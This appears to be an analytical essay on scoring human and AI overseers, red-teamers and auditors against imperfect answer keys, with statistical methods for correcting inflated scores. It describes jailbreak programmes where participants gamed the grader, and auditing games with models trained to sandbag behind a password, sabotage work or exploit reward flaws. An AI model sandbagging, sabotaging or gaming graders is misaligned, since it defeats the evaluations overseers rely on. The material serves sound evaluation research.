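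Anthropic paid people to attack a chatbot protected by a new set of filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimate that 183 people actively took part. Each tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. A grading model compared their answers with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half of the unprotected model's average score. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

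In the most serious reports, participants had mainly exploited the grading rather than defeated the filters. Some reworded the questions until they sounded harmless, and others drew out long answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unprotected model's answers. When they later ran a sample of the participants' prompts on a model with no safety training, only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions.

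The pass mark affected the results here too. Nine of the 113 reports answered more than six questions at the half-score mark, but none answered more than five when answers had to match the unprotected model's level of detail. The study shows that people with money at stake will find a grader's weaknesses, though it does not show how much participants learned from the feedback.

### Red-teamers who judge their own attacks

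In early studies, attackers often judged their own success. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on Anthropic's models of the time. The researchers asked the workers to make the AI behave badly but deliberately did not define "harmful". After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, about 35% of attacks succeeded.

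Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was κ = 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Attackers may see their work somewhat differently from reviewers, but the reviewers did not agree closely with one another either. Ganguli and colleagues called the agreement poor to fair, and doubted that the workers could assess some replies, such as instructions for making weapons or drugs.

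A model also scored how harmless each reply was. By this measure, chatbots trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's ability from the model's scores, and some workers came out as much more effective than others. But the scoring model was trained on the red-teamers' own choices of the more harmful of two replies at each turn. If they shared a mistaken idea of harm, the model could learn it and then give them high scores for attacks that fit it. About 50 workers made about 80% of the attacks, so their ideas probably had the most influence. Letting workers' own judgments shape the measure of their ability is criterion contamination, which also occurs when raters are scored against a majority vote that includes their own.

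Counting successes can also reward repetition. Some workers reused a single template, asking for insults about one group after another. Each success added to the count, but the later ones revealed little new.

Self-rating is still used, as in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, where participants decided which of their own attempts had worked. The researchers report that most participants struggled at first and improved markedly after their first success. These participants may have become better attackers or more willing to call a reply harmful. Participants who were more sensitive to bias also reported more successes (r = .49), which fits either explanation.

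Self-rating is easier to defend in that study than in most because the participants had ties to South Korea's regional universities, and the attacks were meant to bring out prejudice against people like them. They are well placed to say whether a reply demeans them, while a crowdworker is not similarly qualified to judge whether a poison recipe would work.

### Experts and generalists

Few studies directly compare expert and lay red-teamers. The closest is *A Holistic Approach for Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, an older, undated report from the data company Scale AI. Slack, Wang and colleagues asked 14 generalists and 27 experts in information security and computer science to get harmful replies about malicious software from GPT-4. The generalists had long experience of red-teaming but no special knowledge of malicious software, so the study compares two kinds of expertise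 rather than experts with lay people.

All participants rated their own success from 1 to 5, and a 3 or higher counted as a success. The generalists succeeded in about 80% of conversations. Experts who did the same task succeeded in 46%. Some of the experts saw examples of successful attacks for some tasks, and they succeeded in 52% of the tasks without examples. The experts rated the harm in their successful attacks as more severe than the generalists rated the harm in theirs.

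Slack and colleagues suspect that the generalists did better because years of red-teaming projects had selected people with a talent for it. But the experts may have been stricter in rating their own attempts. A security specialist can see that a program would not run, while a generalist may see only that the chatbot wrote something that looks like malicious software. Participants flagged 59% of the generalists' successes as needing an expert to evaluate them fully. In 100 conversations, the generalists would count 80 successes, 47 of them flagged. Their success rate would range from 33% if none of the 47 was really harmful to 80% if all were, and the experts' rate was 46%. The self-ratings therefore cannot show which group was better at attacking, and the severity ratings have the same weakness.

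More recent studies do not fill the gap. Anthropic's programme drew both newcomers and experienced red-teamers, but it judged success with the grading model that participants learned to exploit. The study of stereotypes had no expert group, and its participants rated themselves.

Researchers now also compare human red-teamers with machines. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models. The researchers took a set of test scenarios that came with attacks written by human red-teamers and replaced those attacks with new ones from GPT-Red. The new attacks had a much higher average success rate than the human-written ones. The paper adds that this does not make GPT-Red better than human red-teamers in general. The result covers only attacks that hide instructions in material an AI system reads.

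### Finding faults without keeping score

Many red-teamers would reply that their job is to find faults, and that nobody should treat the results as a test of skill. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this for much of red-teaming and limit their argument to comparisons of success rates. One harmful reply proves that a fault exists, regardless of who found it or how many attempts it took, so a company should fix the faults behind both A's five harmful replies and B's twelve. For that purpose, a lenient judge mostly wastes time, because engineers can discard the false alarms. A strict judge does more damage, because it can hide a fault that someone has found.

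This reply fails once an organization uses the counts to hire, pay or train people. It also helps little when red-teamers find nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find risks does not show that the risks are low, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. If A searches a new chatbot for dangerous technical advice and finds none, the company has learned little, however high A's success rate was last time.

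## Testing overseers on problems with known answers

When auditors find nothing wrong with an AI system, their report is more informative if someone else knows which faults, if any, it had. Researchers can plant a fault in advance, set tasks whose answers a machine can check, or wait for later results to settle the question. An overseer can't score well on such tests merely by making the same mistakes as a panel, but the faults in a test may not resemble those in ordinary work.

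### Programming with an agent that makes mistakes

In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks participants had to run before submitting their work. In the last two, the code failed those checks and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

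One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and running the supplied example might not reveal this. A participant could expose the bug by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They were usually confident even when they missed a defect, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they fixed one (4.30 out of 5 against 4.12 in the first round of tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second).

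Beginners fixed about 2 of 12 defects (17%) and advanced programmers about 8 of 14 (57%), so the gap between them is based on very few cases.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Careful reading may have helped them find defects, but repairing a defect also took time. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But finding a defect could itself make people feel thorough.

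### What weaker criteria would have shown

The same 71 pieces of work look very different under other criteria:

| What counts as success | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| The code passes the required checks | 100% | 100% |
| The participant did some further checking | 92% | 91% |
| The participant tested a risk relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| The participant's test could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
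| The participant recognized the defect | 31% | 54% |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Beginners and advanced programmers appear equally good on the required checks alone, and nobody appears to improve. Counting who did further checking gives almost the same result. Both criteria greatly overstate people's skill in each round. They also hide the gain between rounds, because a score that starts near 100% has little room to rise.

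The 43 misses show why activity is a poor guide. In 6 of them, participants ran only the required checks. In 23, they did only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 5, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another 5 they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't see what it meant. In the last 4, they recognized the defect but failed to repair it.

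### Did the feedback work?

The score rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw the results for their first three solutions. Because the defects were planted, participants could not have raised this score by learning a panel's opinions.

Easier tasks do not explain the rise either. The researchers varied which set of tasks came first, and the improvement remained after they adjusted for each task's difficulty. But its size is uncertain. If every task counts as a separate observation, the improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 46 percentage points, given the margin of error.

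The table suggests that participants improved most clearly at noticing what was wrong. They recognized far more of the defects in the second round, though they were no more likely to do further checking. They did not become detectably better at judging their own success, since their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed (4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second).

There was no group without feedback, so practice or wariness could also explain the improvement. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. Expecting traps helps in an experiment where the agent gets four out of six tasks wrong, but the habit may fade in a job where most of the code is fine.

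To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to do the second round without seeing their results. If that group also rose from 28% to 43%, the feedback would account for only 8 points of the 23-point gain. A test some weeks later, with fewer defects, would show whether the improvement lasts.

### Mistakes the researchers did not write

Researchers can avoid inventing faults by collecting mistakes that AI models have already made. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, which tested 86 Python programmers on assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result lacks a required property. Participants saw a short program, assumed to be correct, and decided whether an assertion described its behaviour accurately.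 Half of the assertions were wrong, meaning they would reject at least one correct result.

Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. In one example, the program was supposed to list the numbers that two lists share, without repeats. The wrong assertion required repeats whenever a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the people shown it noticed the mistake, while 92% of those shown the correct version accepted it.

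These figures also show how the mix of assertions affects a score. With equal numbers of correct and wrong assertions, overall accuracy is about 61%. If only one assertion in ten were wrong, the same people would score 71%, and someone who approved everything without reading it would score 90%. Even with a perfect key, researchers need to report accuracy on correct and wrong assertions separately.

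Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, expertise in Python or use of AI tools predicted accuracy. In the coding-agent experiment, by contrast, better programmers fixed more defects. The tasks were different, and both studies relied on people's descriptions of their own skill. The value of programming skill probably depends on what people have to check, much as clinical experience helps with some judgments and not others.

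Some assertions came with explanatory comments. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people were less accurate than with a complete comment, but more confident than with no comment. A reviewer who relies on an agent's description of its own work faces the same risk.

The errors were real, but the researchers filtered the sample, excluding trivial or very long assertions and programs whose purpose was ambiguous. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so they may be poor examples of the mistakes that current models make.

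The score must also give more weight to serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an experiment in which expert developers worked with code reviews written by a language model. The reviews helped them find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found. A score that counted all problems equally would show that the reviews helped, without showing that the benefit was limited to minor problems.

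### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train an AI model to have a hidden aim or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game organized by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The game included no harmless models designed to look suspicious, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden aim or habit in a model that had none.

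In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether overseers could tell which models were sandbagging. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during an evaluation, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous system. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave the harmless ones distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. It was easy to verify which models sandbagged because they performed much better when a prompt contained a secret password.

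The auditors, a team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to study the five models. They read the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

In the next phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also retrain the models. Training on a single worked example from the evaluation made the sandbaggers perform at their full ability, which helped the auditors identify the one they had missed. But retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Someone who accused every model would also have classified two correctly, and would have earned a perfect score if only the share of sandbaggers caught had counted.

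The auditor did much better in a later game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher had two hours to review reports and conversations produced by an AI auditing agent. He classified all five models correctly. Someone tossing a coin for each model would do that about 3% of the time.

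The human researcher was essential because the agent's summary report and average scores clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but this evidence was hard to spot among about 2,100 conversations per audit, many with milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Scores of one in five and five in five don't show that the second auditor was more skilled, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, while the sandbagging game was designed to fool its auditors. The harmless models also affected the difficulty. Treutlein and colleagues note that the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. A fair comparison would give both auditors the same models, or models known to be equally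 hard to audit.

Hints also change the difficulty of a test. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two nearly identical models, one of them on data containing hidden harmful behaviour, and another team tried to identify the harmful one. With some methods, the second team succeeded every time, but only with hints from the team that had trained the models. Auditors of a real system have nobody to give them hints, so this result is weak evidence of how they would do on their own.

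### How planted faults differ from natural ones

*AuditBench* shows that the way a fault is planted can greatly affect how often it is found. Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing references, and had the same AI investigator examine all of them. They taught some models the behaviour through documents that described it and others through example conversations. They also used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. Averaged across its tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest combination of methods and 22% on the hardest. A human auditor's score could also depend on these choices, which are unrelated to the auditor's skill.

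Planting a fault can also leave clues that a natural fault would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. For example, after a model was trained on false facts about baking cakes, its internal activity showed signs of cookery even when it processed unrelated text. An AI investigator with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. An auditor who uses such traces may be detecting the planting rather than the fault. Mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the traces, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour.

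Tests also differ from real work in how often faults appear. Half of the coding agent's initial mistakes came with a visible failure, which may have kept participants alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and participants overall did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, though, a test full of faults will overstate how alert people are during a long run of good work.

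Finally, a test covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant, which makes it a deficient criterion. In the coding-agent experiment, the results depended heavily on the choice of defect. Participants fixed 9 of 12 defects in the refund task but only 1 of 12 in a task about timetables, where the agent's code merged back-to-back classes into one. The researchers had not noticed this difference during their pilot. The same people would have scored much higher on a test built around refund errors than on one built around timetable errors.

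The same weakness can exaggerate the value of training. Suppose the kinds of fault in a test make up 40% of the faults in real work. A training course raises a reviewer's catch rate for those kinds from 70% to 90% but leaves it at 20% for everything else. The reviewer's test score rises by 20 points, but their catch rate in real work rises by only 8, from 40% to 48%. Researchers could make the test more representative by copying faults from past incidents, but it would still lack the faults that nobody has noticed.

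Auditors can also miss out on credit for finding something real. The models in *AuditBench* kept some odd habits from before researchers planted new behaviours in them, and an investigator that reported only those habits would not get credit. Planting a known fault also doesn't entirely remove the need for a judge. The investigator in *AuditBench* described its ten best guesses in words, and another AI model decided whether any matched the planted behaviour.

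### Waiting for research results

Researchers can test answers to an open research question by running experiments, even though nobody knows the right answer in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model. It tested 24 human experts and 20 AI models. Each proposed an experiment, read the results and decided what to try next. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, so programming skill had less effect on the outcome. The final score was the solution's performance on test data that the expert or model had not seen.

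*TASTE* scores agreement with researchers' preferences, so someone who shares those researchers' mistaken enthusiasms can do well. *TasteVal* gives credit for a fashionable idea only if it works.

The main measure compares the computing time an expert and a model need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37.

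Even when the outcomes are real, the apparent rate of progress depends on the measure used. The leading models' advantage has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by computing time. Their performance relative to the experts has doubled only about every 15 months if the measure is the quality of their final solutions, regardless of computing time. Both results are informative, but they give very different impressions of how fast the models' research judgment is improving.

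Measuring outcomes does not prevent cheating either. Some submissions broke the rules, most often by training on data reserved for checking progress. An AI auditor looked for such violations, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed them by hand and discarded the results. They also supplied the problems and chose ones that give quick, easily verified feedback. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether someone can choose a problem worth solving or judge work whose results take years to appear.

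Other tests use scientists' later choices as the outcome. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models research papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared the proposals with papers that appeared in the same fields between January and August 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

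A match shows that scientists pursued a similar idea, not that the idea was good. If everyone in a field follows a fad, a model that predicts the fad will score higher than one that proposes a neglected but better approach. Zhong and colleagues recognized this problem and asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the worst ratings to proposals that matched no published paper, which suggests that most of those proposals were not good ideas the field had overlooked. But the experts may share their field's preferences, so their ratings are not fully independent evidence.

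Citations are an imperfect proxy for research quality too. Researchers may cite a paper because it is useful, because its authors are famous or because they dispute it. A reviewer who always favoured popular topics and well-known laboratories might predict citations accurately without being able to tell good research from bad.

A fairer test of research reviewers would be to have them choose between proposed experiments before anyone knows the results, and then run all the experiments, including those they rejected. If a laboratory runs only the experiments its reviewers approve, it won't find out which good ones they rejected.

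## Estimating the inflation when the answer key is imperfect

Researchers who suspect that an answer key contains errors can estimate how much those errors have distorted an overseer's score. They can re-check a random sample of the items, using any method that is more accurate than the key. Methods that avoid re-checking depend on assumptions about how people's errors are related, and researchers seldom know whether those assumptions hold.

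### Re-checking a random sample

Researchers can use an audit to estimate both numbers in the formula for inflation, e(2s − 1). They draw items at random from the test, establish the right answers by a stronger method, and count how often the key was wrong (e) and how often the overseer made the same mistake in those cases (s). If a panel's opinion served as the key for a code reviewer, the stronger method might be to run each program on hundreds of inputs.

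Suppose an audit of 100 two-option items finds 12 errors in the key, and the overseer makes 9 of the same errors. Then e is 12%, s is 75%, and the score is 6 points too high (0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06).

This estimate is imprecise because s depends on only 12 items. The 95% interval for s runs from about 47% to 91%. With e held at 12%, the inflation could be from −1 to +10 points, so the key might slightly understate the overseer's skill. Allowing for uncertainty in e as well widens the range to about −1 to +13 points. An audit of 400 items with the same proportions would narrow it to between 3 and 9 points.

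Using the whole test gives a somewhat more precise estimate than ignoring the key and scoring the overseer on the audited items alone. If the overseer scored 80% on 2,000 items, subtracting the 6 points gives an estimated true accuracy of 74%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 100 audited items alone would give a margin of about 9 points. The unaudited items add more precision when the key is more accurate.

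The same audit can correct a measured gain if trainees answer the audited items before and after training. If a trainee shared 5 of the key's 12 errors before training and 9 afterwards, the measured gain is 8 percentage points too large (2 × 0.12 × 4/12 = 0.08).

The auditors should see neither the overseer's answers nor the key's, because either could sway them. They also need evidence that does not mislead them in the way the overseer and the key were misled. Suppose the auditors catch all three of the key's errors that the overseer avoided, but only six of the nine that the overseer shared, because the items with shared errors are deceptive. They would estimate the inflation at 3 points instead of 6.

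In an audit of randomly chosen items, the key is right for most of them, and those items reveal nothing about s. Researchers can save work by checking more of the items they consider most informative, if they weight the results to match the whole test. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) shows how much the weighting can matter. The study compared two ways of answering 179 questions. An AI judge assessed the answers to all of them, and experts assessed some. On 22 questions, the experts' labels showed a gain of 24.9 points in how well the answers covered the question. But the AI judge's scores showed a much larger gap on those questions than on the full set (29.9 points against 10.0). After weighting, the estimated gain for all 179 questions was 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0. The interval is wide partly because the experts had labelled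 only two of the 88 questions on which the judge's scores showed no gap.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

Re-checking only the items on which the overseer and the key disagree is an appealing shortcut, since one of them must be wrong. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. In the 1990s, many of them used it to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established test made mistakes, so a correct result from a new test could be counted as an error. Researchers therefore ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed and used the results to correct the key.

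Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, objected that this makes the new test look too good, even if the third test is perfect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates the problem in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) with an example of 220 patients:

| | Patients | New test right | New test wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
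| The two tests disagree | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| The two tests agree | 211 | 204 | 7 |
| Total | 220 | 212 | 8 |

The new test agrees with the old one on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, run only on the nine patients where they disagree, shows that the new test was right for eight of them. Agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%. But the new test is right for only 212 patients, or 96.4%, because the 219 include seven patients whom both tests got wrong and nobody re-checked.

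This procedure can only raise the score, because researchers reopen disagreements but never agreements. Even if they settled the nine disagreements by coin toss, agreement would rise to about 98% on average.

Once the disagreements are settled correctly, the only errors left in the key are the ones the overseer shares. The overseer no longer loses marks for right answers but still gets marks for wrong ones, so the inflation becomes e × s. In the audit example, the inflation is 9 points instead of 6. In the FDA's example, the original score was half a point too low and the revised score is 3.2 points too high.

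Defenders of the method claimed that its estimates of how often a test clears healthy people were usually less biased than estimates based on the old test alone. Hadgu disputed this in *Discrepant analysis* (1999). For overall accuracy, the formulas show that re-checking the disagreements can make the error smaller or larger. If the key is wrong on 10% of items and the overseer shares a tenth of those errors, re-checking changes a score 8 points too low into one 1 point too high. But if the overseer shares more than a third of the key's errors, the revised score is further from the truth than the original. Researchers who have checked only the disagreements do not know whether re-checking made the score more accurate.

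Re-checking the disagreements at both sessions only halves the inflation in a measured gain. In an earlier example, an overseer's true accuracy fell from 70% to 62.5% while the score rose by 7.5 points. After such a re-check, the overseer would score 74.5% both times, which would still hide the decline.

Researchers still use the procedure. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive samples "improved" to 95.3% after further testing of disagreements. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* handles the same situation better. It reports that a third test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements, without changing any of the original results.

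An appeals process for AI raters has the same flaw. Raters will challenge items they were marked wrong on, but they have no reason to challenge items where the key has the same wrong answer they gave.

The remedy is to re-check a random sample of the agreements too, and weight it accordingly. This can take a lot of work because shared errors may be rare. In the FDA's example, a random third of the 211 agreements would contain only two or three of the seven shared errors on average. The FDA's 2003 draft of the guidance warns that the sample may need to be so large that checking everything would be simpler.

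### Scoring each rater against the others

When no stronger method exists, researchers can at least keep a rater's own vote out of the key. With a leave-one-out consensus, they score each panel member against the majority or average of the other members. This removes the advantage raters get from being scored partly against their own answers, but it doesn't correct for mistakes that panel members share.

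Scoring each rater against the majority vote of the others also gives every rater a different key, which tends to hide real differences in skill. Suppose one of four raters is right 95% of the time, the other three are right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best rater is scored against a key from the three weaker raters that is right only 78% of the time. Each weaker rater's key includes the best rater's vote and is right 89% of the time. The best rater therefore scores 76% and the others 66%, so the true gap is 25 points but the measured gap is only 10.

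In the Redpine study, the AI model Sonnet 5 matched the experts' leave-one-out consensus better than the experts did (0.86 against 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect). *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* attributes part of this lead to disagreement among the experts and describes the result as alignment with a noisy panel. A consistent judge who shares the panel's average bias can outscore every member.

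Comparing people with each other can show whether they depart from a standard in the same way. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), ten experts chose between pairs of structures. The researchers counted a vote as an error if it went against a computed score. If two experts each make such errors independently on 30% of comparisons, they should disagree with each other on 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Of the 45 pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicted. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the experts shared a criterion.

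However, the count alone does not prove it, because some comparisons may be hard for everyone. Suppose two experts each err on 10% of the easy half of the comparisons and 50% of the hard half. Each has an overall error rate of 30%, but they will disagree on only 34% of comparisons, even if they judge independently. The researchers therefore grouped the comparisons by difficulty, measured by the difference between the two structures' scores, and made a separate prediction for each group.

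The cause of shared errors doesn't change the amount of inflation, but it does affect the remedy. A panel with a different background may not share the first panel's beliefs, but it may find the same items just as hard.

### Estimating accuracy from the pattern of answers

Latent-class models treat the true answers as hidden and estimate them together with each rater's accuracy. Dawid and Skene developed a well-known version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), for medical records in which clinicians disagree about the same patients. The procedure starts with a provisional key, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against it. It then recalculates the probability of each possible answer to every item, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

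Like cultural consensus theory, the basic model assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is known. But it estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can describe a rater who is good at catching dangerous replies and poor at clearing safe ones.

With three raters and two options, researchers cannot use the data to test the assumption that the raters' errors are independent. The raters can produce eight patterns of answers, and the frequencies of these patterns provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: the share of replies that are dangerous, and two accuracy rates for each rater. Estimating them uses all seven numbers, which leaves none for checking the model. If researchers add even one unknown for a link between two raters' errors, the data no longer determine a single solution.

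Five raters supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which leaves room to estimate some correlations between the raters' errors. The FDA warns that even then, different models can fit the data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) measured how much a wrong assumption distorts estimates of test accuracy in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They simulated 500 people who each took five tests for a disease that half of them had. One test resembled a laboratory culture and gave negative results for 99% of uninfected people. The other four resembled blood tests and did so for about 90%. All five typically detected 65% of infections. In some simulations, the four blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, while the culture's errors were unrelated to theirs. Keddie and colleagues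 generated 1,000 datasets for each scenario.

When the blood tests missed the same people but the model assumed independent errors, the 95% interval for the culture's clearance rate contained the true value in only 8% to 13% of runs, rather than the expected 95% or so. The model usually underestimated this rate, probably because it would tend to class a patient as healthy when all four blood tests missed an infection, and then count a positive culture as a false alarm. A careful overseer could likewise lose credit for catching a danger that four colleagues with the same training all missed.

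Models that allowed for the link among infected people did much better, and their intervals contained the true value in about 97% of runs. Treating the culture as a perfect key gave the worst results. None of the intervals contained the true clearance rate of the culture or the blood tests, and the estimates for the blood tests were 10 to 20 points too low. Keddie and colleagues conclude that wrongly assuming independence is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

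The successful models already specified that the culture was independent and that the four blood tests were linked. Researchers may not have this kind of information in practice. Someone studying five human raters may not know which of them share a misconception, or whether all five do.

The team also re-analysed data from 320 patients in Thailand tested for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Three models that allowed for different links between errors predicted the data about equally well, and better than the others. Their estimates of the share of infections that the culture caught were 60%, 67% and 74%.

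The FDA recommends reporting the results of several such models. Researchers without their own audit can similarly try several values of s in the inflation formula. If earlier audits suggest that keys of this kind are wrong on 12% of items, an overseer who scores 80% has a true accuracy of about 85% if s is 30%, and 70% if s is 90%. This range shows how much the conclusion depends on the unknown value of s, but not which estimate is right.

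### Scores that need no right answers

Weiss and colleagues tried out the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index, a measure of consistency, on arithmetic and golf. It divides discrimination (how much a judge's ratings vary between items) by inconsistency (how much they vary when an item is repeated). *Empirical assessment of expertise*, which introduced the index, reports two studies in which it distinguished experts from non-experts.

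Weiss and colleagues argue that a judge can easily improve one property at the expense of the other. Someone who gives every reply a 5 is perfectly consistent but does not discriminate at all. In their view, doing well on both requires accurate evaluation. But a consistently wrong judge, like the clinician who always reads staring eyes as suspicion, can outscore a more accurate one. In this example, two judges rate the harm in four replies from 0 to 10, each on two occasions:

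| Reply | True harm | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9, 7 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 7, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5, 3 | 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 3, 1 | 8, 9 |

Judge A is right on average but inconsistent between sessions. Judge B ranks the replies in exactly the wrong order, perhaps because the most dangerous ones are the most polite. Both discriminate equally, since the variance of each judge's average ratings is 6.7. The variance between repeated ratings is 2 for Judge A and 0.5 for Judge B. Their indices are therefore 3.3 and 13.3, so Judge B scores four times as high despite ranking the replies backwards. Training Judge A to follow politeness consistently would look like a large improvement.

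Results with real experts are mixed. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. In the first of two studies, the groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores. Either the index failed to detect the pilots' expertise, or experience had not improved this kind of judgment. The index is more useful for finding poor judges than for certifying good ones, because someone who rates the same reply 2 one day and 9 the next cannot be right both times.

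Peer-prediction scores reward people for how well their answers predict other people's. Economists and computer scientists developed them mainly to encourage honest answers when nobody can check the truth. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a version that subtracts two people's rate of agreement on different items from their rate of agreement on the same item. Someone who always answers "safe" gains nothing, because the two rates are equal.

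A misleading cue that raters share can inflate this score too. The raters in the earlier example who relied on disclaimers agreed on 68% of replies, although they were right only half the time. Their answers to different replies matched 50% of the time, so they scored 18 points. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get the same score.

Some related methods also ask people to predict how others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If raters predict that 20% of the panel will call a reply dangerous but 35% do, the method selects "dangerous" even though most raters said "safe". This can correct a common mistake when some people recognize it and know that others will make it, but it can't help if the whole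 panel misses the danger.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge how much a score depends on its key only if the study gives enough detail. A study of overseers should report:

- who made the key, what evidence they used, and whether they had seen the overseer's answers or an AI system's opinion;
- how many items the researchers planned, used and dropped, and why, with unclear items counted first one way and then the other;
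- a full table of the overseer's answers against the key's, since overall agreement can hide a weakness;
- e and s with their intervals, both before and after any training, and how the auditors established the right answers;
- the gain on a second criterion whose errors have a different source.

Alkhattab and Bokhary examined five reporting guidelines that apply to AI in medical imaging. All five cover how researchers made the labels, but none covers whether they made them independently of the test.

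The full table matters most when faults are rare. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests look equally good on overall agreement, since each agrees with the comparison method on 96.5% of 572 people. But the first test matches only 40 of the comparison method's 59 positive results, while the second matches 40 of 41.

A second answer key can reveal when a gain comes from learning the first key's mistakes. The earlier overseer's true accuracy fell from 70% to 62.5% while the score against the first key rose. Against a second key that is 90% right, with errors unrelated to the overseer's, the score would fall from 66% to 60%.

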